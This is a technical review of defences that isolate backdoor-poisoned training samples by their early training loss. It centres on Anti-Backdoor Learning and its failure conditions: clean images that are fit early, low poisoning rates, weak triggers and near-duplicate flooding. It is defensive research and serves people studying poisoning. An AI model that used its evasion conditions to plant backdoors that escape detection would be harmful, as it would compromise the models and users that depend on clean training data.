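# Failure conditions of loss-gap isolation of poisoned training samples

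## How isolation by early loss works and how it is scored

A backdoor makes a neural network output a class chosen by an attacker, the target class, whenever an input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the network by tampering with the data on which someone else will train it. The attacker only needs to add the trigger to a small share of the training examples and make sure those examples are labeled with the target class. The network then learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

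Loss-gap isolation is a defence against such poisoning. It relies on the tendency of networks to fit poisoned examples within the first few epochs (passes through the training data), before they fit most of the clean ones. A defender can measure how well the network fits each example early in training and mark the best-fitted ones as suspect. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no clean reference data or knowledge of what the trigger looks like. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes low early loss as a central inspiration for defences that work during training, and treats Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 method, as the formal version of this idea. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three later methods that extend ABL. Nearly all the evidence comes from image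 classifiers and may not carry over to other kinds of data.

### The attacks

The poisoning rate, ρ, is the share of the whole training set that the attacker poisons. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) divide poisoning attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images and relabels them as the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so a person who checks the labels against the images finds nothing wrong.

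CIFAR-10, the dataset in most of these experiments, has 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes, so a clean-label attacker with one target class cannot exceed ρ = 10%. Some papers instead report the rate for these attacks as a share of the target class, which makes the number ten times larger. For example, when Zhao and Wressnegger poison 50% of the target class on CIFAR-10, ρ is 5%.

Eight attacks recur in the evidence. The first five usually come in dirty-label form and the last three are clean-label.

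- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch, such as a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, onto the image.
- Trojan adds a fixed watermark-like pattern that the attacker gets by reverse-engineering a trained network.
- Blend mixes a second picture or a noise pattern faintly into the whole image.
- Dynamic, also known as Input-aware or IAB, uses a generator network to make a different trigger for each image.
- WaNet adds no pattern and instead bends the image slightly with a fixed warp.
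- SIG lays a sinusoidal wave over images of the target class.
- CL, also known as label-consistent, LC or CLB, adds adversarial noise and a patch to images of the target class.
- Narcissus, from 2023, is a clean-label attack designed for an attacker with limited information.

In the original Dynamic and WaNet attacks, the attacker also controls training. With ABL, the defender trains the network, so experiments on ABL have to adapt such attacks, for instance by poisoning the data with a pre-trained generator.

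### The gap in early loss

The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss. For each image the network outputs a probability for every class. If f_y(x) is the probability that it gives to the label y attached to image x, the loss on that image is

ℓ(x, y) = −log f_y(x).

The general formula sums over all classes, but the label puts all its weight on one class, so the other terms vanish. A ten-class network that has learned nothing gives each class a probability of 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3. A probability of 0.61 on the label gives a loss of about 0.5, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The loss measures how well the network's prediction agrees with the label in the dataset, whether or not that label is correct. If an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a cat and relabels it "aeroplane", the picture reaches a low loss as soon as the network has learned to associate the trigger with "aeroplane".

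In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues trained a small image classifier (WideResNet-16-1) on CIFAR-10 nine times, each time poisoning 10% of the images with a different attack. They plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. The poisoned loss fell much faster in the first few epochs for all nine attacks, and it was almost zero after two epochs for six of them. It fell more slowly for SIG and for two attacks that work on the network's internal features rather than on visible patterns. Plots for BadNets, Trojan and Blend on two other image datasets also show a gap between the two losses.

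Li and colleagues explain that the backdoor is the easier task. A clean dataset always contains some difficult images that the network needs many epochs to fit, while the trigger is a single explicit cue that always points to the same class. They also argue that an effective attack can hardly avoid being easy to learn, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need a higher poisoning rate, which attackers want to keep low.

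Isolation depends on how individual examples rank by loss, so this argument, though good for averages, doesn't settle whether it works. The poisoned examples must have lower losses than even the easiest clean images. At 10% poisoning, CIFAR-10 contains 45,000 clean images, and if the network fits one in ninety of them as fast as the poison, 500 clean images could be isolated by mistake. Zhao and Wressnegger found that after ordinary training, most of the examples with the lowest losses were poisoned, but some clean examples had losses close to those of poisoned ones, so no fixed loss threshold could separate the two precisely.

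Li and colleagues rejected the obvious defence of training normally for about five epochs and then deleting every low-loss example. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss even when the average loss of the poisoned set is near zero, and missing a few may be enough for the attack to work, since Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer does not help, because after about epoch 20 many clean examples also have low losses. Their method, ABL, is meant to address both problems by maintaining the loss gap during early training and by not depending on finding all the poison.

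### Anti-Backdoor Learning step by step

The defender in ABL controls the training run but does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, or how much. The default schedule has 20 epochs before isolation, 60 of further training and 20 of unlearning. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences, uses the same schedule on CIFAR-10, as listed in its supplementary material.

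For the first 20 epochs the network trains on the whole dataset with a modified loss, which Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent (LGA):

L_LGA = sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

While an example's loss is above γ, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once the loss drops below γ, the sign turns negative and the same training step pushes the loss back up. This keeps clean examples around γ, at a probability of roughly 0.61 on their label, and stops their loss from drifting down to zero. The upward push also applies to poisoned examples, whose losses, according to Li and colleagues, fall steeply enough to escape it. The method therefore assumes that poisoned losses fall enough faster than clean ones to keep dropping below γ despite the push.

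If γ is too large, the network learns the clean task badly, and if it is too small, the two groups do not separate. In their tests, a larger γ widened the gap but made training less stable. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, LGA raised the share of isolated images that were really poisoned from 26% to 100%. An older technique against overfitting, the flooding loss |ℓ − b| + b, performed about as well in their comparison. This is expected because, with b = γ and both applied to the same loss value, the two formulas have the same gradient everywhere except at the threshold. BackdoorBench's *defense.abl* documentation lists the two as interchangeable options.

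At the end of epoch 20, the turning epoch, the defender computes the loss of every training example and isolates the 1% with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. This share is the isolation rate, p. The step assumes that the examples with the lowest loss are poisoned and that there are enough poisoned examples to fill the isolated share. Li and colleagues state the second assumption by taking p to be much smaller than the poisoning rate, ρ, say 1% against 10%. But the defender does not know ρ, so they cannot check this assumption before choosing p.

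The choice of turning epoch made fairly little difference. Li and colleagues tried epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40 against four attacks at 10% poisoning. They scored the final network by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. The ASR ranged from 1.1% to 4.1% for BadNets and from 18.5% to 25.3% for Dynamic, and epoch 20 was the best choice overall. ABL is more sensitive to errors in the selection, which it makes only once. Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, object that poisoned examples that slip into the clean group at this point are hard to deal with later in training.

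The model then trains normally for 60 epochs to recover the clean accuracy (accuracy on test images without a trigger) that LGA has held back. Li and colleagues describe this stage as training on the full dataset, but the log on the official *Anti-Backdoor Learning* code page (2021) shows 774 batches per epoch. That fits the 49,500 images left after isolation, in batches of 64; all 50,000 would make 782. The difference hardly matters for the backdoor, because at 10% poisoning at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in the data either way, and the ASR stays at 100% throughout the log. The method lets the backdoor grow stronger during this stage on the assumption that the last stage will remove it.

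That last stage is unlearning. The network keeps its loss low on the remaining examples while training *raises* its loss on the isolated ones:

L = average ℓ over the remaining set − average ℓ over the isolated set.

Here ABL also relies on the backdoor trigger leading to one particular class. If the network stops linking the trigger to that class on 500 images, the link should weaken on all the others as well. In a BadNets demonstration on the code page, five epochs of unlearning on 500 isolated images reduced the ASR from 99.99% to 0.48%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.9%.

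Unlearning assumes that the isolated images are poisoned, since raising the loss on clean images damages the network's normal performance. It also assumes that breaking the link between the trigger and its target class disables the trigger. *Don't Shift the Trigger* found that plain gradient ascent can instead redirect the trigger to other classes. The ASR counts only the original target class, so a redirected trigger would look like successful unlearning.

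Li and colleagues varied the isolation rate p from 1% to 20% on CIFAR-10. They found that a higher rate reduced the ASR further, because unlearning had more poisoned examples to use, but also lowered clean accuracy, because more clean examples went into unlearning too. They judged rates below 5% to work reasonably well against the six attacks they tested.

### Precision, recall and false positive rate

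Three scores describe the quality of an isolated set. Precision is the share of isolated examples that are poisoned. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the defender isolated. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that the defender isolated.

The relative importance of precision and recall depends on what happens to the isolated set afterwards. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) accepts somewhat lower precision for higher recall, because missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than flagging a few clean ones. That is sensible when the user intends to delete the flagged images. ABL instead prioritises precision. It needs a small isolated set that is almost entirely poisoned, and it tolerates very low recall because unlearning is supposed to generalise.

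Li and colleagues compared unlearning with discarding the isolated images and retraining from scratch on the rest. For BadNets with 10% poisoning and 1% isolation, retraining left the ASR at 100%, because about nine tenths of the poison was still in the data, while unlearning reduced it to 3.04%. When they raised the isolation rate to 20%, which was high enough to remove most of the poison, retraining reduced the ASR to 11.21%. A recall of 10% was therefore enough for unlearning, at least for BadNets, but not for discarding and retraining.

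The three scores are not independent. The number of poisoned examples in the isolated set, as a share of the whole dataset, equals precision × p, and it also equals recall × ρ. Hence

recall = precision × p / ρ,

and the false positive rate is (1 − precision) × p / (1 − ρ). Anyone who knows the two rates and one score can work out the others, which is a handy check on published tables. Even a hopeless ranking, for example, cannot push the false positive rate above p / (1 − ρ), or about 1.1% when p is 1% and ρ is 10%. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poison in imbalanced datasets, reports a false positive rate of 3.9% for ABL against BadNets, so unless most of the data was poisoned, that experiment must have isolated far more than 1%.

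A useful baseline is random isolation, which gives an average precision of ρ and an average recall of p. The 26% precision for BadNets without LGA is poor, but at 10% poisoning it is still more than twice this baseline.

### The ceilings that a fixed isolation rate imposes

Even if every poisoned example ranks ahead of every clean one, the scores can fall short of 100%, because the defender isolates a fixed number of examples regardless of how many are poisoned.

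Let the dataset have N examples. The attacker has poisoned ρN of them and the defender isolates pN. The isolated set cannot contain more poisoned examples than its own size, and it cannot contain more than exist. The number of correct isolations is therefore at most the smaller of pN and ρN, and a perfect ranking reaches exactly that number. Dividing it by pN gives the ceiling on precision, and dividing it by ρN gives the ceiling on recall:

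precision ≤ min(1, ρ/p)

recall ≤ min(1, p/ρ)

At least one of the two ceilings is always 100%, and both are 100% only when p = ρ. In that case, the number of samples isolated equals the number poisoned, so precision and recall are equal however good or bad the ranking is.

A published version of these formulas is wrong. *MADE* (Lin, Li and Wang, 2024), a study of backdoors in graph data (nodes joined by links, as in molecules), prints both ceilings with "max" instead of "min" and with the ratios upside down. As printed, the ceiling on precision is 200% when the defender isolates twice as many examples as the attacker poisoned. The precision and recall headings in the paper's results table are also swapped, as the identity between the two scores confirms. The numbers are consistent once the headings are switched back.

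On CIFAR-10, ABL isolates 500 of the 50,000 images by default. The table gives the best possible outcome at each of the five poisoning rates BackdoorBench uses.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Highest precision | Highest recall | Clean images isolated | Poisoned images left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% | 10% | 0 | 4,500 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 100% | 20% | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
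| 0.5% | 250 | 50% | 100% | 250 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 10% | 100% | 450 | 0 |

At 10% poisoning, the highest possible recall is 10%, a limit set by the choice of p rather than by the quality of the ranking. At 0.1% poisoning, even if the network fits all 50 poisoned images before anything else, the defender also isolates 450 clean images and then trains the network to misclassify them. The false positive rate makes this problem look small, because 450 of 49,950 clean images is only 0.9%, but precision is just 10%. This case matters in practice because the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with only 50 poisoned images. If the dataset contains no poison, all 500 isolated images are clean.

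### A wrong ranking and a wrong cut-off

Isolation can thus fail because of the ranking or the cut-off. The ranking is wrong when clean examples have lower losses than poisoned ones. The cut-off is wrong when p does not suit ρ, so that even a perfect ranking would isolate some clean images or miss some poisoned ones. A measured precision or recall can reflect both errors, but comparing it with the ceiling separates them. The gap between 100% and the ceiling is due to the cut-off, and any further shortfall in the measured score is due to the ranking.

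Lin and colleagues' results, with the headings corrected, show that similar precision figures can have different causes. The results concern graphs rather than images, and a plain cross-entropy ranking without LGA. On a dataset of 2,000 graphs with 10% poisoning, isolating the 5% with the lowest loss gave a precision of 37%, and isolating 20% gave 38%. At 5% isolation, precision could have reached 100%, so the ranking accounts for the whole 63-point shortfall. At 20% isolation, precision could not exceed 50% because only 10% of the graphs were poisoned. The cut-off therefore accounts for 50 of the 62 missing points, and the ranking for the other 12.

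A wrong cut-off and a wrong ranking need different remedies. A better estimate of ρ would fix a wrong cut-off, if the defender could get one, but it would do little for a wrong ranking. In the graph experiment, precision stayed between 37% and 39% at all four isolation rates that Lin and colleagues tried. To fix the ranking, the defender has to change how the network trains or what is measured. An attacker can cause both failures by poisoning fewer images, which lowers the maximum possible precision once ρ drops below p and also weakens the ranking. When Li and colleagues compared BadNets at 1%, 5% and 10% poisoning, the loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly at the lower rates.

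## Clean examples that are fit as quickly as poisoned ones

A few hundred clean images with losses near zero barely affect the average clean loss that Li and colleagues plotted, but they can make up most of an isolated set of 500 images.

The clean examples also have numbers on their side. Suppose the cut-off catches a share a of the poisoned examples (the recall) and a share b of the clean ones (the false positive rate). The ratio of poisoned to clean examples in the isolated set is then

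precision / (1 − precision) = (a / b) × ρ / (1 − ρ).

At 10% poisoning, the last factor is 1/9. For half of the isolated set to be poisoned, a poisoned example must therefore be nine times as likely as a clean one to fall below the cut-off. For a precision of 95%, it must be 171 times as likely.

Li and colleagues first tested isolation with ordinary training. They used BadNets to poison 10% of each of three image datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. They trained for 20 epochs and isolated the 1% of images with the lowest loss, then repeated the test with LGA at γ = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The clean counts and the ratio a/b in the table are calculated from their precision figures.

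| Dataset | Images isolated | Precision without LGA | Clean images among them | a/b | Precision with LGA, all three γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 26% | about 370 | 3.2 | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 124 | 21% | about 98 | 2.4 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 393 | 89% | about 43 | 73 | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, a poisoned image was about three times as likely as a clean one to be among the 1% with the lowest loss. But there were nine clean images for every poisoned one, so three-quarters of the images in that 1% were clean.

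The network learned the backdoor easily. In the earlier experiment with the same kind of network, the average BadNets loss was almost zero after two epochs. Li and colleagues attribute the poor isolation to the clean losses, which nothing keeps from falling in ordinary training and which overlap with the poisoned losses by epoch 20. Only about 130 of the 5,000 poisoned images were isolated, so most of the poisoned images were presumably well fitted but ranked behind a few hundred clean ones. At that stage, the ranking depends on tiny differences in confidence, such as the difference between label probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9995.

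The 89% on GTSRB is harder to explain, and Li and colleagues do not discuss it. Zhao and Wressnegger describe GTSRB as easier to learn than CIFAR-10, which should have produced more early-fit clean images, not fewer. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for GTSRB and 0.1 for the other two datasets, so the model may have fit fewer of the clean GTSRB images by epoch 20. The test changed the dataset and the learning rate together, so it cannot separate their effects.

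### What local gradient ascent changes

Setting γ to 0 turns LGA off, because cross-entropy is never negative and the sign in the formula never flips. With γ at 0.5, the clean images whose loss would have fallen near zero by epoch 20 stay around 0.5 instead, and any example with a loss well below that stands out.

The formula doesn't distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, though. LGA stops clean examples whose loss falls slowly from dropping below the threshold. A clean example whose loss falls as steeply as a poisoned one's can still drop below it, and a poisoned example that the network learns slowly can stay near the threshold with the clean ones.

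The jump to 100% precision shows that, on these three datasets, practically no clean image ranked within the first 1%. But clean images could start at rank 501 on CIFAR-10 without affecting the score, so the test does not measure how precise isolation would be at a rate of 5% or 10%. The test also uses BadNets, whose single fixed patch is among the easiest triggers to learn.

Li and colleagues found that ABL's isolation step as a whole was more precise than two older detection methods, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, on all six attacks in their comparison. But the comparison did not include a run without LGA, so it does not show how much LGA contributes on the other five attacks.

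Discouraging overconfidence is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 1 on every label, and then isolated the most confident examples. This did much worse than ABL at reducing the ASR of the Dynamic, Trojan and Blend attacks. They suspect that clean and poisoned examples ended up with similar confidence. This is plausible because label smoothing sets the same confidence ceiling for every example, which leaves poisoned examples less room to stand out.

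With harder triggers, clean and poisoned losses can still overlap under LGA. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* plots per-example losses for a network trained with ABL against WaNet, and the clean and poisoned losses are not fully separate. Zhao and Wressnegger's results suggest that LGA can also hinder learning of the poisoned examples. Their defence, HARVEY, trains a network to be as strongly backdoored as possible and uses its losses to sort the data. It applies LGA with a threshold of only 0.01. When they raised the threshold to 0.02, the network learned the Dynamic and WaNet triggers less well and HARVEY sorted the data less accurately, especially for Dynamic.

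*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) also appears to allow for clean images in the isolated set. It uses the 1% that LGA isolates as the starting point for a finer search through the network's internal features. For each feature, it takes the maximum over the isolated set rather than the mean, because a few clean images in such a small set could easily distort the mean.

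### When to rank the losses

In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the examples have to be ranked before around epoch 20, when many clean ones catch up with the poisoned ones. LGA should extend this window, and the full results of Li and colleagues' turning-epoch test give some idea of whether it does. Each cell shows the final network's ASR and then its clean accuracy, in per cent, at 10% poisoning and 1% isolation.

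| Turning epoch | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 / 85.3 | 5.0 / 85.1 | 16.3 / 84.2 | 25.3 / 84.1 |
| 20 | 3.0 / 86.1 | 3.7 / 87.5 | 16.2 / 84.1 | 18.5 / 85.3 |
| 30 | 3.2 / 85.6 | 3.8 / 87.3 | 19.9 / 83.8 | 20.6 / 85.2 |
| 40 | 4.1 / 84.3 | 5.0 / 85.1 | 18.8 / 81.5 | 19.2 / 83.4 |

ABL still works at epoch 40, so LGA probably keeps the clean losses up for longer. But these scores describe the final network, not the isolated set. The set's precision could have dropped a good deal without changing the ASR much, since unlearning can work with a small number of poisoned images.

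The drop in clean accuracy is a little more worrying. For every attack, clean accuracy was 1.8 to 2.5 points lower when LGA ended at epoch 40 than when it ended at epoch 20. This could be because the unlearning set contained more clean images, or because LGA ran longer, which holds back the clean task and leaves less of the 100-epoch schedule for recovery. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

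The best time also seems to depend on the attack. Epoch 10 gave the lowest ASR for BadNets and the highest for Dynamic, whose trigger differs from image to image. The network may need longer to learn the Dynamic trigger, although the differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. A defender does not know which attack they face, so they cannot tune the epoch to it. Li and colleagues suggest switching when the average training loss levels off, which does not require knowing the attack. This rule is more likely to carry over to other networks and datasets than a fixed switch at epoch 20.

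### How sensitive isolation is to γ

Li and colleagues conclude that precision is not sensitive to γ, because it stayed at 100% for all three values above zero. But Zhao and Wressnegger later write that the right γ depends on the attack, since networks learn different triggers at different speeds. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* also lists ABL among the defences that are sensitive to their settings.

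These findings are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Li and colleagues varied γ from 0.5 upwards against one attack and evaluated the isolated set. Zhao and Wressnegger tried values from 0 to 0.5 against six attacks and evaluated the final network. A setting can isolate 500 BadNets images perfectly and still be a poor choice against WaNet.

The sensitivity matters more for a defender than for a researcher. Zhao and Wressnegger ran ABL at six values of γ and used the best result, and *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports the best result of a grid search. A defender cannot do the same, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. Both comparisons therefore probably overstate how well ABL would work in practice.

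Even with this advantage, ABL sometimes failed in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 4.1% with the small WideResNet-16-1 that Li and colleagues used, but 55.8% with the larger ResNet-18. On GTSRB, the same change of network raised the ASR from 5.6% to 99.9% for WaNet and from 31.7% to 97.7% for Blend. A larger network may fit the clean images sooner, which would narrow the loss gap, but we can't tell from the ASR whether isolation or unlearning failed.

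Setting γ to 0.5 also makes sense only for a particular loss function. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) applies ABL to contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same image. Contrastive losses have a different scale, so the experiment sets γ to the same fraction of the largest loss as in ordinary classification.

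### Which clean examples the network fits early

Li and colleagues suggest that ABL could be useful even on clean data, because it would keep a network from overfitting to examples that are too easy. This implies that a low early loss is a sign of an easy example, and that poisoned examples are only one kind.

**Simple images.** Some evidence comes from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), which added a shallow two-layer branch alongside a normal image classifier and averaged their outputs. Under five attacks, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network in the first few epochs. The branch mostly learned the backdoor, but it also learned some easy clean images.

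A further test gives a rough idea of how much clean knowledge went into the shallow branch, which Zhu and colleagues discard after training to remove the backdoor. When they weighted the two branches equally throughout training, the main network reached 82.2% clean accuracy against BadNets. When they adjusted the weights so that the main network could relearn what the branch had already learned, it reached about 89.8%. They attribute the difference to clean knowledge that stayed in the discarded branch. This supports the idea that networks learn some clean images as early as the poison, but it does not show how many would enter an isolated set, because Zhu and colleagues did not rank examples by loss.

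**Near-duplicates.** Zhu and colleagues also explain why networks learn the poison so fast. Each training step follows the sum of the gradients (the directions of steepest change in the loss) over a batch. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a label, so their gradients point the same way and add up, while those of clean images partly cancel out because the images vary. If this is right, networks should also quickly learn any group of clean images that closely resemble each other and share a label.

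Zhao and Wressnegger tested an extreme case in which an attacker who knows about HARVEY tries to hide the poison by flooding the dataset with copies of one clean picture of an aeroplane. HARVEY still found nearly all the poison, but it also isolated many more clean images. For the Trojan attack with "aeroplane" as the target class, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 85.4% to 57.9%. Since HARVEY missed almost no poison, this implies that precision fell from about 75% to about 41%. For WaNet, F1 fell from 80.0% to 52.8%.

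The test involved HARVEY, which can isolate as many images as it finds suspicious. ABL isolates a fixed number, so the same attack could hurt it differently. If an attacker added more than 500 copies to a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, and the network fit them before the poisoned images, the copies could fill the whole isolated set and leave ABL no poisoned images to unlearn. It is an open question whether the copies would rank first under LGA.

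Blend and SIG spread their triggers over the whole picture, where they can look like natural background texture. Li and colleagues suspect this makes the poison harder to isolate and unlearn, because clean images can contain similar patterns. After ABL, Blend still had an ASR of 16% to 25% on their three datasets, compared with 3% or less for BadNets. This fits their explanation but doesn't test it. The SIG result fits less well, since ABL reduced its ASR to 0.1% on CIFAR-10.

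**Clean members of the target class.** A network that has learned a backdoor often gives the target class a higher probability on all inputs, which lowers the loss on every image with that label. Suppose a ten-class network gives the target class a probability of 0.5 on every input and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes. A clean image of the target class then has a loss of 0.69, and a clean image of any other class has a loss of 2.89.

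Some of this advantage exists before the network has learned anything about the images. If an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 by choosing images at random from all classes, about 9,500 of the 50,000 images have the target label, and about 4,500 of these are clean. A network that had learned only how common each label is would give the clean target-class images a loss of about 1.66 and all other clean images about 2.41. Clean images in a class that is large for any other reason have the same advantage.

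Zhao and Wressnegger's histograms show the effect in a trained network. They plot a variant of the loss called reverse cross-entropy, which for a given image equals

C × (1 − f_y(x)),

where C is a constant. This falls whenever the probability on the label rises, just as ordinary cross-entropy does. For any one network the two losses therefore put the examples in the same order, and a defender who isolates the lowest 1% gets the same images from either. The histograms are relevant to ABL for this reason, even though ABL uses a different formula.

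On CIFAR-10 with 10% Blend poisoning, HARVEY's first round of training on the examples most likely to be poisoned leaves a wide loss gap between the poison and most of the clean images. After the last round, when the network is most strongly backdoored, most clean images of the target class have low loss, as the poison does. A final network trained without these images had poor clean accuracy, so HARVEY goes back to the first-round network to recover them. A network from round 9 recovered fewer because it was already biased toward the target class.

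More training on the backdoor therefore does not always improve the ranking, because it separates most clean images from the poisoned ones but moves clean images of the target class closer to them. HARVEY's last network is an extreme case, since it is trained to raise the loss on clean images. ABL's network also trains on the whole dataset and should be less biased.

### Fine-tuned pretrained networks

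The ABL and HARVEY results above come from image classifiers trained from scratch. A pretrained network starts with useful knowledge, so it may fit many clean examples within the first epoch on the poisoned data. In a generative language model, many clean answers may have a low loss even before fine-tuning, while a poisoned answer that conflicts with the model's usual output would start with a high loss. For isolation to work, the loss on the poisoned answers would then have to fall below the loss on the clean ones. This is a reason to doubt that early-loss isolation carries over to pretrained models, but it is not a measured result.

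The closest evidence comes from text classification. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, for three epochs on poisoned datasets. Following earlier work, it described how easy each example was by the mean and spread of the probability the model gave its label during training. Most poisoned examples had a high mean probability, but so did some clean ones, and the two mix in one region of the plot for SST-2, a film-review dataset.

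To sharpen the difference, He and colleagues scored each example by

μ = average over epochs of 1 / (1 − p),

where p is the probability on the example's label. The score is 100 when p is 0.99 and 1,000 when p is 0.999, so it stretches out the range in which very confident predictions bunch together. Within a single epoch it ranks examples exactly as the loss does. Averaged over several epochs, it gives most weight to the epochs in which the network was most confident.

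In preliminary trials on SST-2, with rare words such as "cf" and "tq" as the trigger, the examples in the top 5% of this score were typically poisoned, but going further down the ranking risked including clean ones. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences, so the top 5% is about 3,400. At the 20% poisoning rate that He and colleagues mainly studied, about 13,500 sentences are poisoned. If the trials used that rate, selecting more than about a quarter of the poisoned sentences risked including clean ones. The final method takes just the top 1% and then searches for similar examples, because selecting by confidence alone missed too many poisoned examples to be an adequate defence.

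This resembles the result for ABL on images, where the very top of the ranking can be free of errors even though the whole ranking is not. It does not test ABL directly, because He and colleagues averaged over all of training instead of ranking at one early epoch, and did not use LGA to produce the ranking. No one appears to have run an equivalent of Li and colleagues' precision test on a pretrained network, with and without LGA.

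Pretraining might also make the poison easier to find by methods that don't rely on loss. Zhu and colleagues compared the internal features of BadNets images in two ResNet-18 networks, one pretrained on ImageNet and one randomly initialized. The poisoned images formed a fairly separate cluster in the pretrained network but were mixed in with the clean ones in the other. They regard fine-tuning as the easier setting for a defender. But an example can stand out in its features without having an unusually low loss, so this does not solve the problem with ranking examples by loss.

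Whether a model learns from poisoned examples can also depend on the clean data mixed with them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples alone may fail to learn the backdoor, yet learn it reliably when clean examples with the same task and format are added. They saw this in language models and in an image classifier. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own, and the clean ones show the model that the trigger is what matters. They did not measure how early the models fit each example. But if clean data can determine whether a model learns a backdoor, it may also affect how quickly the poisoned losses fall, so a precision measured on one dataset may not hold for the same poison in another.

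## Low poisoning rates and weak triggers

Isolation can fail even if no clean image is unusually easy, because the network may learn the poison too slowly. This can happen when the attacker poisons very few images or uses a trigger that the network is slow to learn. Neither choice necessarily weakens the final backdoor. For example, a network that learns the trigger at epoch 40 still ends training with a working backdoor, but a defender who ranks the losses at epoch 20 does so before those of the poisoned images stand out.

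### Why rare triggers take longer to learn

Each training step moves the network's weights in the direction that lowers the average loss. An image can only influence how the network responds to features that the image contains. Only the poisoned images contain the trigger, so only they push the network to associate it with the target class. If the attacker poisons a tenth as many images, that push is a tenth as strong. Thousands of clean images contain ordinary features such as wings or wheels, so the network still has many examples from which to learn them.

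A small linear model illustrates how this can reverse the order of learning, though its numbers do not come from any experiment. Suppose every image contains one feature that identifies its class, with strength r, and poisoned images also contain the trigger, with strength s. The model scores each class by a weighted sum of these features. Training starts with all weights at zero and uses gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. Each class makes up a share c of the data, and the attacker picks images to poison evenly from all classes.

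The margin of an image is the score of its label minus the highest score of any other class. After a short period of training, the margin of a clean image is proportional to

c r².

The share c appears because only that part of the data changes the weights on the class feature. The strength r is squared because a stronger feature both changes the weights more and contributes more to the score. By the same reasoning, the trigger raises the target class's score in proportion to ρs².

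A dirty-label poison has a further handicap. A picture of a cat that the attacker has relabelled "aeroplane" still looks like a cat, and the model is learning from the clean cats to call it one. This takes c r² off its margin and leaves

ρs² − c r².

The poisoned image is ahead of the clean ones only if this is larger than c r², so the condition is

ρs² > 2c r².

With ten equal classes, c is 0.1. If r is 1 and s is 3, the order reverses at a poisoning rate of about 2.2%.

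| Poisoning rate | Push from the trigger (ρs²) | Margin of a poisoned image | Margin of a clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 2.2% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.3% | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

At 10% poisoning, the poisoned images are far ahead. At 1%, the model still slightly prefers their original class.

The 2.2% figure assumes s = 3. Because the strength is squared, a trigger half as strong needs four times the poisoning rate. With s = 1.4, the order reverses at about 10%, so in this model a weak trigger at a high rate behaves much like a strong trigger at a low rate. With 43 equal classes, the number in GTSRB, each class feature gets a smaller push, so a trigger with s = 3 stays ahead down to about 0.5%.

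The margin also only approximates the loss, which compares the label with all the other classes, not just the highest-scoring one. If the defender ranked samples by loss after the first step, the reversal would occur at about 1.2% instead of 2.2%. The highest-scoring other class dominates the loss later, once the scores have grown further apart.

The model applies only to the start of training. Once a network fits the clean images well, their gradients shrink, while the poisoned images it still gets wrong continue to change its weights. A backdoor can therefore form slowly and still work.

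### Evidence that the order changes

Li and colleagues plotted loss curves for BadNets at 1%, 5% and 10% poisoning. The poisoned loss fell faster at higher rates, which agrees with the first part of this account. However, the curves are averages for a single easy trigger and do not show a reversal.

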